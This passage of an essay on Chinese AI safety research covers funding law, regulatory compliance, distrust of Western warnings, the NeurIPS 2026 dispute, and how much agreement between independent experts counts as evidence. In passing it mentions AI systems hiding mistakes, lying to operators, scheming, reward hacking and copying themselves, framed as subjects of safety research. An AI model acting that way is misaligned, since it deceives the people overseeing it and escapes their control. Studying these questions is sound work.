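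Chinese law makes foreign funding harder to arrange. Under the Overseas NGO Law, a foreign non-profit must either register an office in China or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner. Money for temporary activities has to pass through the partner's bank account and be accounted for separately. Suppose a foundation in London wants to pay three recent graduates in Chengdu to spend a year listing neglected problems. Without an office in China, it first has to find a Chinese organisation willing to act as partner and answer for the project. An informal group of the same size in Berkeley would be easier to fund.

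A 2023 amendment to the Charity Law also states that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. Corvino thinks such rules and the way funding works favour established institutions. The early history fits this view. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. The people who later represented this interest abroad, such as Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, already had secure positions.

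Censorship seems to be a smaller obstacle for research on frontier risks. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* points out that Concordia AI publishes its tests of AI models in both Chinese and English, without apparent difficulty. Censors would be more likely to object to research on how the Chinese state itself might misuse AI.

### Safety as compliance

Many of the people who could discover new problems work at companies, where they see how models behave before anyone else does. According to Lee, Chinese developers usually worry most about breaking rules, especially on politically sensitive content, because a violation can threaten the business. This makes it hard to prioritise catastrophes that may be years away.

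Sacks (2026), in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*, an article on what the West has misunderstood about AI safety in China, gives a non-political example of domestic limits. Many companies that Sacks met in China in the summer of 2026 were anxious about new AI companion rules meant to prevent self-harm and suicide. Some had removed their agents from app stores. The companies took this danger seriously, but the regulator had decided that they should focus on it.

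Chinese developers also publish little about their tests. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises the results:

| Published safety information | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A test result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
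| Such a result at or before launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The companies may have tested many of these models privately. According to Lee, DeepSeek reportedly evaluates its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. The count also begins in 2021, when few developers anywhere published tests for dangerous capabilities. Without a Western figure calculated the same way, it does not show how far Chinese companies lag behind Western ones.

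However, private tests do little to help a developer frame problems for the field. If engineers in Hangzhou discover that an agent hides its mistakes only when it works with other agents, but their company keeps the finding private, nobody else can use it to name the problem or build a test for it. An American laboratory that finds and publishes it a year later will get the credit. Better disclosure would therefore help Chinese developers define problems even if it did not make their models safer.

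### Scepticism about Western warnings

In September 2026, after several leaders of American AI companies called for slower development, China's foreign ministry described the idea as "fearmongering" and state media described it as a "Cold War playbook", Lee reports. According to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. The Straits Times reports that many people in China find predictions of doom remote and distinctly Western.

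Engineers were suspicious too. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu that spread widely that month. Liu thought AI could raise everyone's standard of living, or a few companies could keep the best systems for a tiny minority. He trusted neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to prevent the second outcome, and compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent but found the comments on the post overwhelmingly supportive. Some readers dismissed the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as alarmism.

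Liu expected AI to match his own skill at writing kernels, the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips, within six months to a year. He felt unable to stop, because other companies would carry on without him. He saw dangers in AI but disagreed about which comes first. If the main danger is that a few companies control AI, the remedy is to make powerful models cheap and open. If it is misuse or loss of control, open release can make matters worse, because nobody can recall a downloaded model. Liu framed the problem differently, but in a blog post rather than a research programme.

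Distrust of the people giving a warning can also hide agreement about the danger. Zhang reports that political analysts in Beijing look for a coordinated plot against China behind American statements and tend to underestimate how sincerely Americans hold their beliefs. Technologists used to think they shared their American colleagues' aims and have only recently begun to see those colleagues as opponents. Someone who rejects a proposal because Amodei made it might accept the same proposal from Andrew Yao.

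Chinese opinion is also more varied than these reactions suggest. Sacks describes a September 2026 report on frontier risks, linked to China's internet regulator, that one could mistake for an American or European document. It covers attacks on power, transport and hospitals, as well as catastrophic loss of control of superintelligent AI. Two months later, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. However, jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

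### Kyle Chan's comparison with climate change

China has changed its position on a global risk before, in the case of climate change. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) begins the comparison in 1988, when China helped found the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. For years afterwards, China resisted binding commitments because it feared for its growth. Some Chinese commentators described a Western "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold China back.

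Chan sees a domestic assessment published in 2006 as a turning point. Twelve government agencies spent four years on it and found that climate change already threatened China's ecosystems and food supply. President Hu Jintao still argued in 2007 that rich countries should cut their emissions first. But in 2011 clean technology became a core part of the five-year plan, and talk of a conspiracy faded, possibly in part because of censorship. Chan concludes that Chinese leaders will take large-scale AI risks seriously once they see them as a threat to China and not as a foreign demand, even if they don't believe that superintelligence is near.

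The comparison makes it plausible that today's scepticism is temporary, but the two cases differ. The agencies could point to droughts that had already damaged Chinese farming, whereas a study of loss of control would have to rely more on tests and forecasts. Clean energy also reduced China's dependence on imported oil and gave it a huge industry, while AI safety offers no such obvious reward.

Recognising a danger would not automatically give China more influence over how others define it. Funding 200 new posts to work on Western benchmarks, for example, would increase participation without changing the agenda. A Chinese equivalent of the 2006 assessment might do more, because the researchers writing it would have to decide for themselves which harms to look for.

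### The NeurIPS dispute of 2026

All three explanations apply to a dispute over who could take part in NeurIPS 2026. On 23 March the conference published a handbook that linked to a search tool for American sanctions. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026), the policy barred submissions from researchers at sanctioned institutions. The tool covered dozens of Chinese organisations, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. Tan Zhi Xuan, the computer scientist in Singapore, announced that she would not review papers that year, although the rule did not affect her.

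On 27 March the organisers replaced the link and apologised. NeurIPS (2026) explained that the linked tool went well beyond the restrictions the conference has to follow, and blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and the lawyers. The incident still showed that American law applies to the conference's authors wherever it meets, since the foundation is in San Diego even though the main site in 2026 is Sydney.

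The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential national body, responded the same day. In its *Statement* (2026), CAST ended its funding for scholars to attend NeurIPS and said it would no longer recognise papers accepted there. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reports that CAST accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony" into academic life. CAST kept to its decision after the apology.

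Exclusion started the dispute, but the broad rule lasted only four days and ended before the May paper deadline, so if fewer Chinese researchers submitted, the rule itself did not stop them. Domestic pressure lasted longer. A Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because submitting might seem "politically incorrect" and harm their careers.

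Calls for a separate Chinese system of conferences reflected a disagreement about who should run the venues, not about which safety problems matter. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." National bodies also asked the organisers of Chinese conferences how to make them more competitive. Such conferences might give Chinese researchers more control over the agenda at home, but might also make it harder for people abroad to notice their proposals.

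The number of Chinese papers at NeurIPS 2026 will give some indication of the effect. If the number falls among university scientists, whose careers depend on official recognition, but not among company researchers, that would suggest CAST's decision mattered more than distrust of the conference.

### Which explanation fits China best

Domestic limits have the best support as a cause, mainly because they explain why Chinese researchers do so much safety research but define few of its problems. Universities reward papers, and solving a known problem is a safer way to publish than proposing a new one. That is also true in America, but foundations and non-profits there pay some people to spend years arguing about what the field should study. China has few such jobs, and its companies mostly follow their regulators' priorities and publish little. The evidence is still thin, since Corvino's account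 contains no funding figures for safety research and nobody has compared similar researchers with and without independent funding.

Exclusion is less convincing as a general explanation, because Chinese researchers now present more papers at NeurIPS than Americans do. It is more plausible for fellowships and forums, where personal contact matters and there are no comparable counts. It might also explain why researchers abroad rarely take up a good proposal from China, but not why there are few proposals.

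Disagreement is easy to document among officials and engineers, but much less so among safety researchers. Most of these researchers use terms such as alignment and red lines, and Zeng Yi's co-alignment is one of the few proposals to reject a Western framing outright. Cognitive Revolution found little dispute among people in Chinese AI that their country's models fall short of Zhou Bowen's rule that safety should keep pace with capability. Scepticism among officials may still explain some domestic limits, since an official who considers loss of control a Western obsession will not create posts to study it.

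Timing also explains part of the pattern. Chinese scientists who took up AI safety in the late 2010s found a list of problems already in use, and the 2021 article by Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen drew on it. Researchers who enter a field late tend to start with the existing list, even if they are well funded and nobody excludes them.

This judgement applies only to China. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born scientist in London, told The Transmitter that he had never attended NeurIPS, partly because American visas take so long. For researchers in Iran, exclusion could well be the main obstacle. Singapore has public money for safety research and good access to Western institutions, so neither exclusion nor lack of funding is an obvious explanation there. African researchers have asked for computing power and an institute of their own. This suggests domestic limits, but it does not show whether Western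 venues would take up their problems if they had both.

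## Whether a narrow range of authors weakens the field's conclusions

A fairly small group of researchers in the United States and Britain chose most of the problems that AI safety research addresses. This matters to people who have to rely on the research but cannot check it, such as a minister deciding whether to spend money on preventing loss of control of AI. The minister could distrust the choice of problems because the researchers are too alike, or find their worries more credible because Chinese scientists share them.

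### The argument from shared assumptions

1. People rarely criticise an assumption that everyone in their group shares.
2. AI safety researchers share many assumptions.
3. These assumptions influence which problems they choose.
4. Their choice of problems therefore deserves less trust than the choice of a more varied group would.

The first premise is old. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that people need open discussion because anyone can be wrong and because a belief formed from one point of view is often partial. Longino's norms for critical communities rest on a similar idea.

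The evidence for the second premise mostly concerns the community that grew up around existential risk, not everyone who now publishes on safety. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, describes a community with clearly defined values and methods. Its hypothetical typical recruit is a computer science student who meets the same ideas at every stage as she joins a campus group, reads books like Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, goes to work on language models at a tech company and reads safety papers on the community's forums in her spare time.

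Safety researchers' contact with their critics in AI ethics also depends on few people. Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics research. But about half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so many safety researchers have at least encountered the terms used in ethics research.

Researchers inside the community also disagree more than outsiders may think. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 experts for their own views rather than those of people they defer to, and found more opposition to the standard positions than expected. However, one question was which research direction would reduce existential risk the most, and experts could disagree about the answer while all accepting that it was the right question.

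On the third premise, Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, gave more than $205 million in under two years for work on advanced AI. Dan Hendrycks considers the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right about the cause, a few people's judgement affected what many newcomers chose to study.

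None of this shows that the missing critics have to come from outside the West. In *AI going rogue?*, a European review of the tacit assumptions behind existential risk, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) want researchers to pay less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how people build AI into society. Adding Chinese authors might not help much. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* describes AI research as dominated by White and Asian, English-speaking men, which would still be true if the field recruited more men from China who read the same English papers.

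### The argument from agreement

1. Chinese and Western scientists work under rival governments and mostly have different employers and funders.
2. Many of them worry about the same dangers, including loss of control.
3. People in such different positions would be unlikely to share a worry without good grounds for it.
4. Their agreement therefore makes the worry more credible.

The Cognitive Revolution podcast describes Chinese researchers as "quite naturally" grappling with the same concerns and developing broadly similar solutions. Logogram also says it is natural for people anywhere to feel anxious about a technology that could transform their world.

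The third premise is the weak point, because people in different positions can also share a worry if they have read the same book. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett describes a student cheating in a logic exam who sits near three equally good classmates. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have another. The answer given by two classmates seems more likely to be right, unless the student saw Chad copy from Beth.

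### How much a second endorsement adds

Suppose 1,000 worries about AI look equally plausible at first and 200 of them are true, so each has a 20% prior probability of being true. A group of scientists has a 90% chance of endorsing a true worry and a 30% chance of endorsing a false one. The table shows how many worries would receive each pattern of endorsement.

| Who endorses the worry | True worries | False worries | Probability that it is true |
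|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has considered it yet | 200 | 800 | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% |
| One group | 200 × 0.9 = 180 | 800 × 0.3 = 240 | 180 ÷ 420 = 43% |
| Two independent groups | 180 × 0.9 = 162 | 240 × 0.3 = 72 | 162 ÷ 234 = 69% |
| Two groups, the second of which copies with probability one half | 180 × 0.95 = 171 | 240 × 0.65 = 156 | 171 ÷ 327 = 52% |
| Two groups, the second of which always copies | 180 | 240 | 180 ÷ 420 = 43% |

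The figures 0.95 and 0.65 assume that the second group copies the first group's endorsement half the time and judges for itself the other half. The probability that it endorses a true worry is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and the probability that it endorses a false one is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. An independent second endorsement raises the probability that the worry is true by 26 percentage points, while one that may be a copy raises it by 9.

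Philosophers disagree about when a dependent opinion should count. Barnett argues that an opinion adds nothing if one could have predicted it with certainty from opinions already known. He is replying to Jennifer Lackey, who argues that Chad's answer still counts for something if he first checked Beth's reasoning, or at least her reliability. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Alvin Goldman's argument against deciding by the number of experts on each side relies on a principle about non-independent opinions that is not true in general. The example with a probability of one half is a compromise that allows for some borrowing without assuming that the borrower merely repeats others' opinions.

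### Where Chinese scientists' worries came from

Huang Tiejun was thinking about machines more intelligent than people by 2015. According to Logogram, he wrote that year that nothing fundamental prevented a "superbrain", which might then improve itself. He was mostly hopeful, but added that it remained to be seen whether people would meet "angels or devils". The Future of Life Institute (2019), an American non-profit, quotes Huang on its open letter, which Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had signed. He thought "this" would happen, optimistically within 15 to 30 years.

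He develops this worry in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which he wrote with Gao Wen and five others. The article traces the risks to three sources: models that people cannot interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and autonomous consciousness that people cannot control. Its recommendations include selecting the system's motivations and giving it human values. Bostrom also uses the term "motivation selection" for one of his two main approaches to controlling a superintelligence, and the article's outline of alignment methods came from Bostrom's book. Logogram adds that the three sources of risk roughly match an earlier Western classification.

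Huang did not need Bostrom to imagine a superintelligence, but he and Gao took part of their argument from him, so their article is not independent support for it. Huang also endorsed the Chinese translation of Stuart Russell's book on alignment in the year the article appeared. Logogram suspects that Zhou Bowen's graph of safety against capability was likewise influenced by a similar graph that METR had published shortly before.

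Lackey would ask whether Huang and Gao checked the ideas they borrowed from Bostrom. They were senior computer scientists who could easily have ignored him, as most Western academics did at the time. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that until quite recently those academics dismissed the alignment community as "very fringe". Nobody could have been certain that two government advisers in Beijing would take Bostrom seriously, so by Barnett's test their agreement counts as some evidence. But their article does not read like a thorough check. Logogram notes that it proposes evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to instil human values, then in the next paragraph says that recreating those values with such algorithms is extremely difficult.

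Zhang Bo of Tsinghua seems to have reached his concerns more independently. He has long argued that machine learning systems lack robustness, controllability and explainability. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when robots became nearly as intelligent as humans, but had already lost it while machines were still rudimentary. His concern is based on the faults of existing neural networks, so it does not depend on any view about superintelligence.

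It is harder to tell whether the philosopher Zhao Tingyang developed his ideas independently. In *The Bostrom of China?*, Ding translated Zhao's long essay on the risks of superintelligence. The title suggests a resemblance to Bostrom, which could reflect either borrowing or a similar line of thought.

It is becoming harder to establish that Chinese researchers' concerns about AI arose independently of Western ones. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI and found that 85% reported the essays neutrally. Two of the essays probably reached more than a million readers each through this coverage. An engineer in Shenzhen who starts to worry about loss of control in 2026 may well have read a summary of *AI 2027* first.

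Signatures on joint statements add even less, since many of the signatories agreed before they met. On the general worry about superintelligence, the record therefore supports a figure closer to the example's 52% than to its 69%. The two arguments are also connected, because the more Chinese scientists took their views from Western books, the less their agreement proves and the more likely they are to share assumptions that nobody in the field criticises.

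### Experiments on different models

Researchers can produce independent evidence on a question that others asked first. American evaluators asked whether a model could copy itself before researchers at Fudan University did, but the Fudan group had to run its own experiments, and its models might have failed. The results of such an experiment can contradict the views of the people who thought of it, while a summary of Bostrom's book only repeats his views.

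The finding that safeguards weaken outside English is particularly good evidence of independent discovery, because three groups reported it too close together in time to have copied one another's results. DeepSeek's work on reward hacking also points to independence, since its engineers would have encountered the problem even if they had never read the American paper that listed it.

Repeating a test on many models is less convincing if every test shares the same flaw. Barnett imagines people trying to determine the sex of a chicken. Dawn judges by its head movements, while millions of others judge by its strut, and both methods are right 90% of the time. If Dawn decides that the chicken is female and all the others decide that it is male, their combined judgment is no stronger evidence than Dawn's, because they all used the same method.

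Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of 18 models may not be fully independent of British work, because the laboratory used some of the same software as Britain's AI Security Institute. If a fault in that software makes harmless behaviour look dangerous, British and Chinese testers could report the same mistake about 18 different models. The models may also share faults because developers train them on much of the same text. The best confirmation would come from a Chinese group testing a new model with its own method.

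### Trust in findings and trust in priorities

The argument from shared assumptions casts doubt on the field's choice of problems much more than on its individual findings. Suppose that a laboratory in San Francisco studies deception only because its funder fears superintelligence. If it reports that a model lied to its operator in 30 of 100 trials, a sceptic in Nairobi can repeat the trials to check that result, which does not depend on the funder's motives.

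But some findings depend on judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Torsten Wilholt points out that researchers constantly balance the risk of a false alarm against the risk of missing something. Anyone who relies on their results also trusts them to have balanced these risks acceptably. For example, a team might find 20 clearly deceptive answers among 1,000 and be unable to classify another 40. It could report a deception rate of 6% if it mainly fears missing deception, or 2% if it mainly fears false alarms.

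Shared assumptions can affect a whole literature even when every researcher is honest. A paper cited by Transformer compares research on "scheming" by AI systems with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, in which hopeful researchers read too much into what the animals did. The paper takes the risk of scheming seriously but calls for more rigour, because much of the evidence comes from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect very powerful AI soon. This problem is less likely to affect findings that need little interpretation, such as the finding that a chatbot gives unsafe answers more often in Bengali.

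One remedy is to make the work easier for outsiders to check. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers publish their materials, document their decisions and have others look for flaws in their results. This would help the sceptic in Nairobi dispute how those 40 answers were classified. It would help less with choosing research priorities, because documenting the experiments that were run doesn't reveal the ones nobody thought of.

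What researchers choose to study also determines which findings exist. If 200 teams test models for deception and one tests whether they leak information between people who share a phone, there will be much more published evidence of deception than of leaks, even if leaks do more harm. A minister who simply counts papers would mistake researchers' interest in a danger for its size.

The argument from shared assumptions is a reason for the minister to doubt the field's ranking of problems and to suspect that some are missing, but not to think that loss of control in particular is overrated. A more varied group might rank it lower, but might also notice ways of losing control that current researchers have overlooked.

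### Does diversity beat ability?

People who want a wider range of authors sometimes cite a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004 and summed up as "diversity trumps ability". It concerns problem-solvers who look for the highest point in a landscape. Each solver moves from its starting point to a place at least as high, but sometimes gets stuck before reaching the top. The theorem assumes that whenever one solver gets stuck, another can find a way up.

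Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argues that once its errors are corrected, the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. To show why, Thompson imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die:

1. Roll the die 50 times. The resulting group of 50 almost certainly includes all six solvers, so it always reaches the top.
2. Roll the die 10,000 times and keep the best 50 solvers. They are almost certainly 50 copies of the single best solver.
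3. The copies all get stuck in the same places, so they cannot help one another, and the first group does better.

Nobody can hire 50 copies of one researcher. Critics of AI safety's narrow membership also need to show, rather than assume, that when one researcher is stuck, someone else can always make progress.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which ten solvers picked at random did better than the ten best out of 6,840. Thompson reproduced this result but found that groups chosen for maximum diversity did worse than the median random group. Thompson concluded that the benefit came from randomness.

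That conclusion depends on how one measures diversity. In the simulation, a solver is a list of three step lengths, and the measure compares two lists position by position. In Thompson's run, three of the ten best solvers use steps of 6, 10 and 17 in different orders. They get stuck at the same points, yet the measure rates two of them as completely different. A list of authors' addresses can likewise overstate diversity if researchers in different countries have read the same books.

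*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who used such results to defend democracy. It argues that ability matters so much in one of these results, "Numbers Trump Ability", that applying it properly would support a form of rule by the knowledgeable.

A more modest claim still holds despite these criticisms. According to *Value of independence between experts*, a group with a wider range of relevant critical viewpoints is less likely to accept a false hypothesis, partly because its experts think for themselves and partly because they know different things. This is a claim about how groups reason, not a theorem, and much depends on whether the viewpoints are relevant. A toxicologist who speaks Hausa can tell a team that its test omits local poisons, which another English-speaking machine learning graduate, from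 whatever country, probably could not do.

### Political and commercial pressure

State pressure does not necessarily prevent Chinese scientists from adding an independent view. Logogram accepts that prudent experts in China avoid contradicting the Party, and that prominent ones sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But experts have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled its position. Most of the statements Logogram collected were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and nobody promoted them in English, so it is unlikely that their main purpose was to reassure foreigners.

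The effect of state pressure depends on whether it forces endorsements or suppresses them. If the state makes the second group endorse a worry half the time, whether or not it is true, the calculation is the same as for copying, and the probability that the worry is true after both endorsements is again 52%. If the state instead suppresses half of the group's endorsements, true and false alike, each remaining endorsement is as strong evidence as it would be without the pressure. The probability of an endorsement falls from 0.9 to 0.45 for a true worry and from 0.3 to 0.15 for a false one. An endorsement is therefore still three times as likely if the worry is true, and the probability after both endorsements is 69%.

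Suppression mainly weakens silence as evidence against a worry. Without pressure, the second group would stay silent on 180 × 0.1 = 18 true worries and 240 × 0.7 = 168 false ones, so its silence would lower a worry's probability from 43% to 10%. With half of all endorsements suppressed, it would stay silent on 180 × 0.55 = 99 true worries and 240 × 0.85 = 204 false ones, so its silence would lower the probability only to 33%.

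Pressure in China seems both to encourage and to discourage discussion of loss of control, because official documents make the subject respectable but the government also wants rapid adoption. The pressure clearly discourages discussion of the Chinese state's misuse of AI. AI Frontiers found that only 43% of the Chinese sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although all four essays discussed it at length. One financial outlet translated almost all of an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei but left out the paragraph that named the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. These omissions were probably due to self-censorship, and perhaps also to readers' greater interest in technology. Chinese silence on state misuse is therefore poor evidence that the danger is small.

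Western researchers also work under pressure. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications. Another former OpenAI researcher said that the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* discusses a journal issue by scholars who think that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish.

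Other pressures encourage warnings about AI. Donors who fear existential risk fund research on it, and Transformer argues that companies use talk of catastrophe to present themselves as the responsible developers. Non-Western researchers can have commercial interests too. Zhang Bo is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems, so he has some incentive to stress their weaknesses.

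These facts only partly answer the objection. They show that it is unfair to discount Chinese opinions alone, but discounting both sides leaves less evidence overall. If separate pressures lead each group to endorse a worry half the time regardless of whether it is true, then out of 1,000 worries, 200 of them true, both groups would endorse about 180 true ones (200 × 0.95 × 0.95) and 338 false ones (800 × 0.65 × 0.65). A worry endorsed by both groups would therefore have only a 35% chance of being true.

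Agreement between researchers is stronger evidence when they face different pressures. A false alarm that helps an American non-profit raise money does not usually help a Chinese professor please a ministry, so agreement between the two is harder to attribute to self-interest. But many scientists on both sides depend on governments or companies that want AI development to continue. If they agree that it can continue safely, that is weaker evidence than their agreement that it is dangerous.
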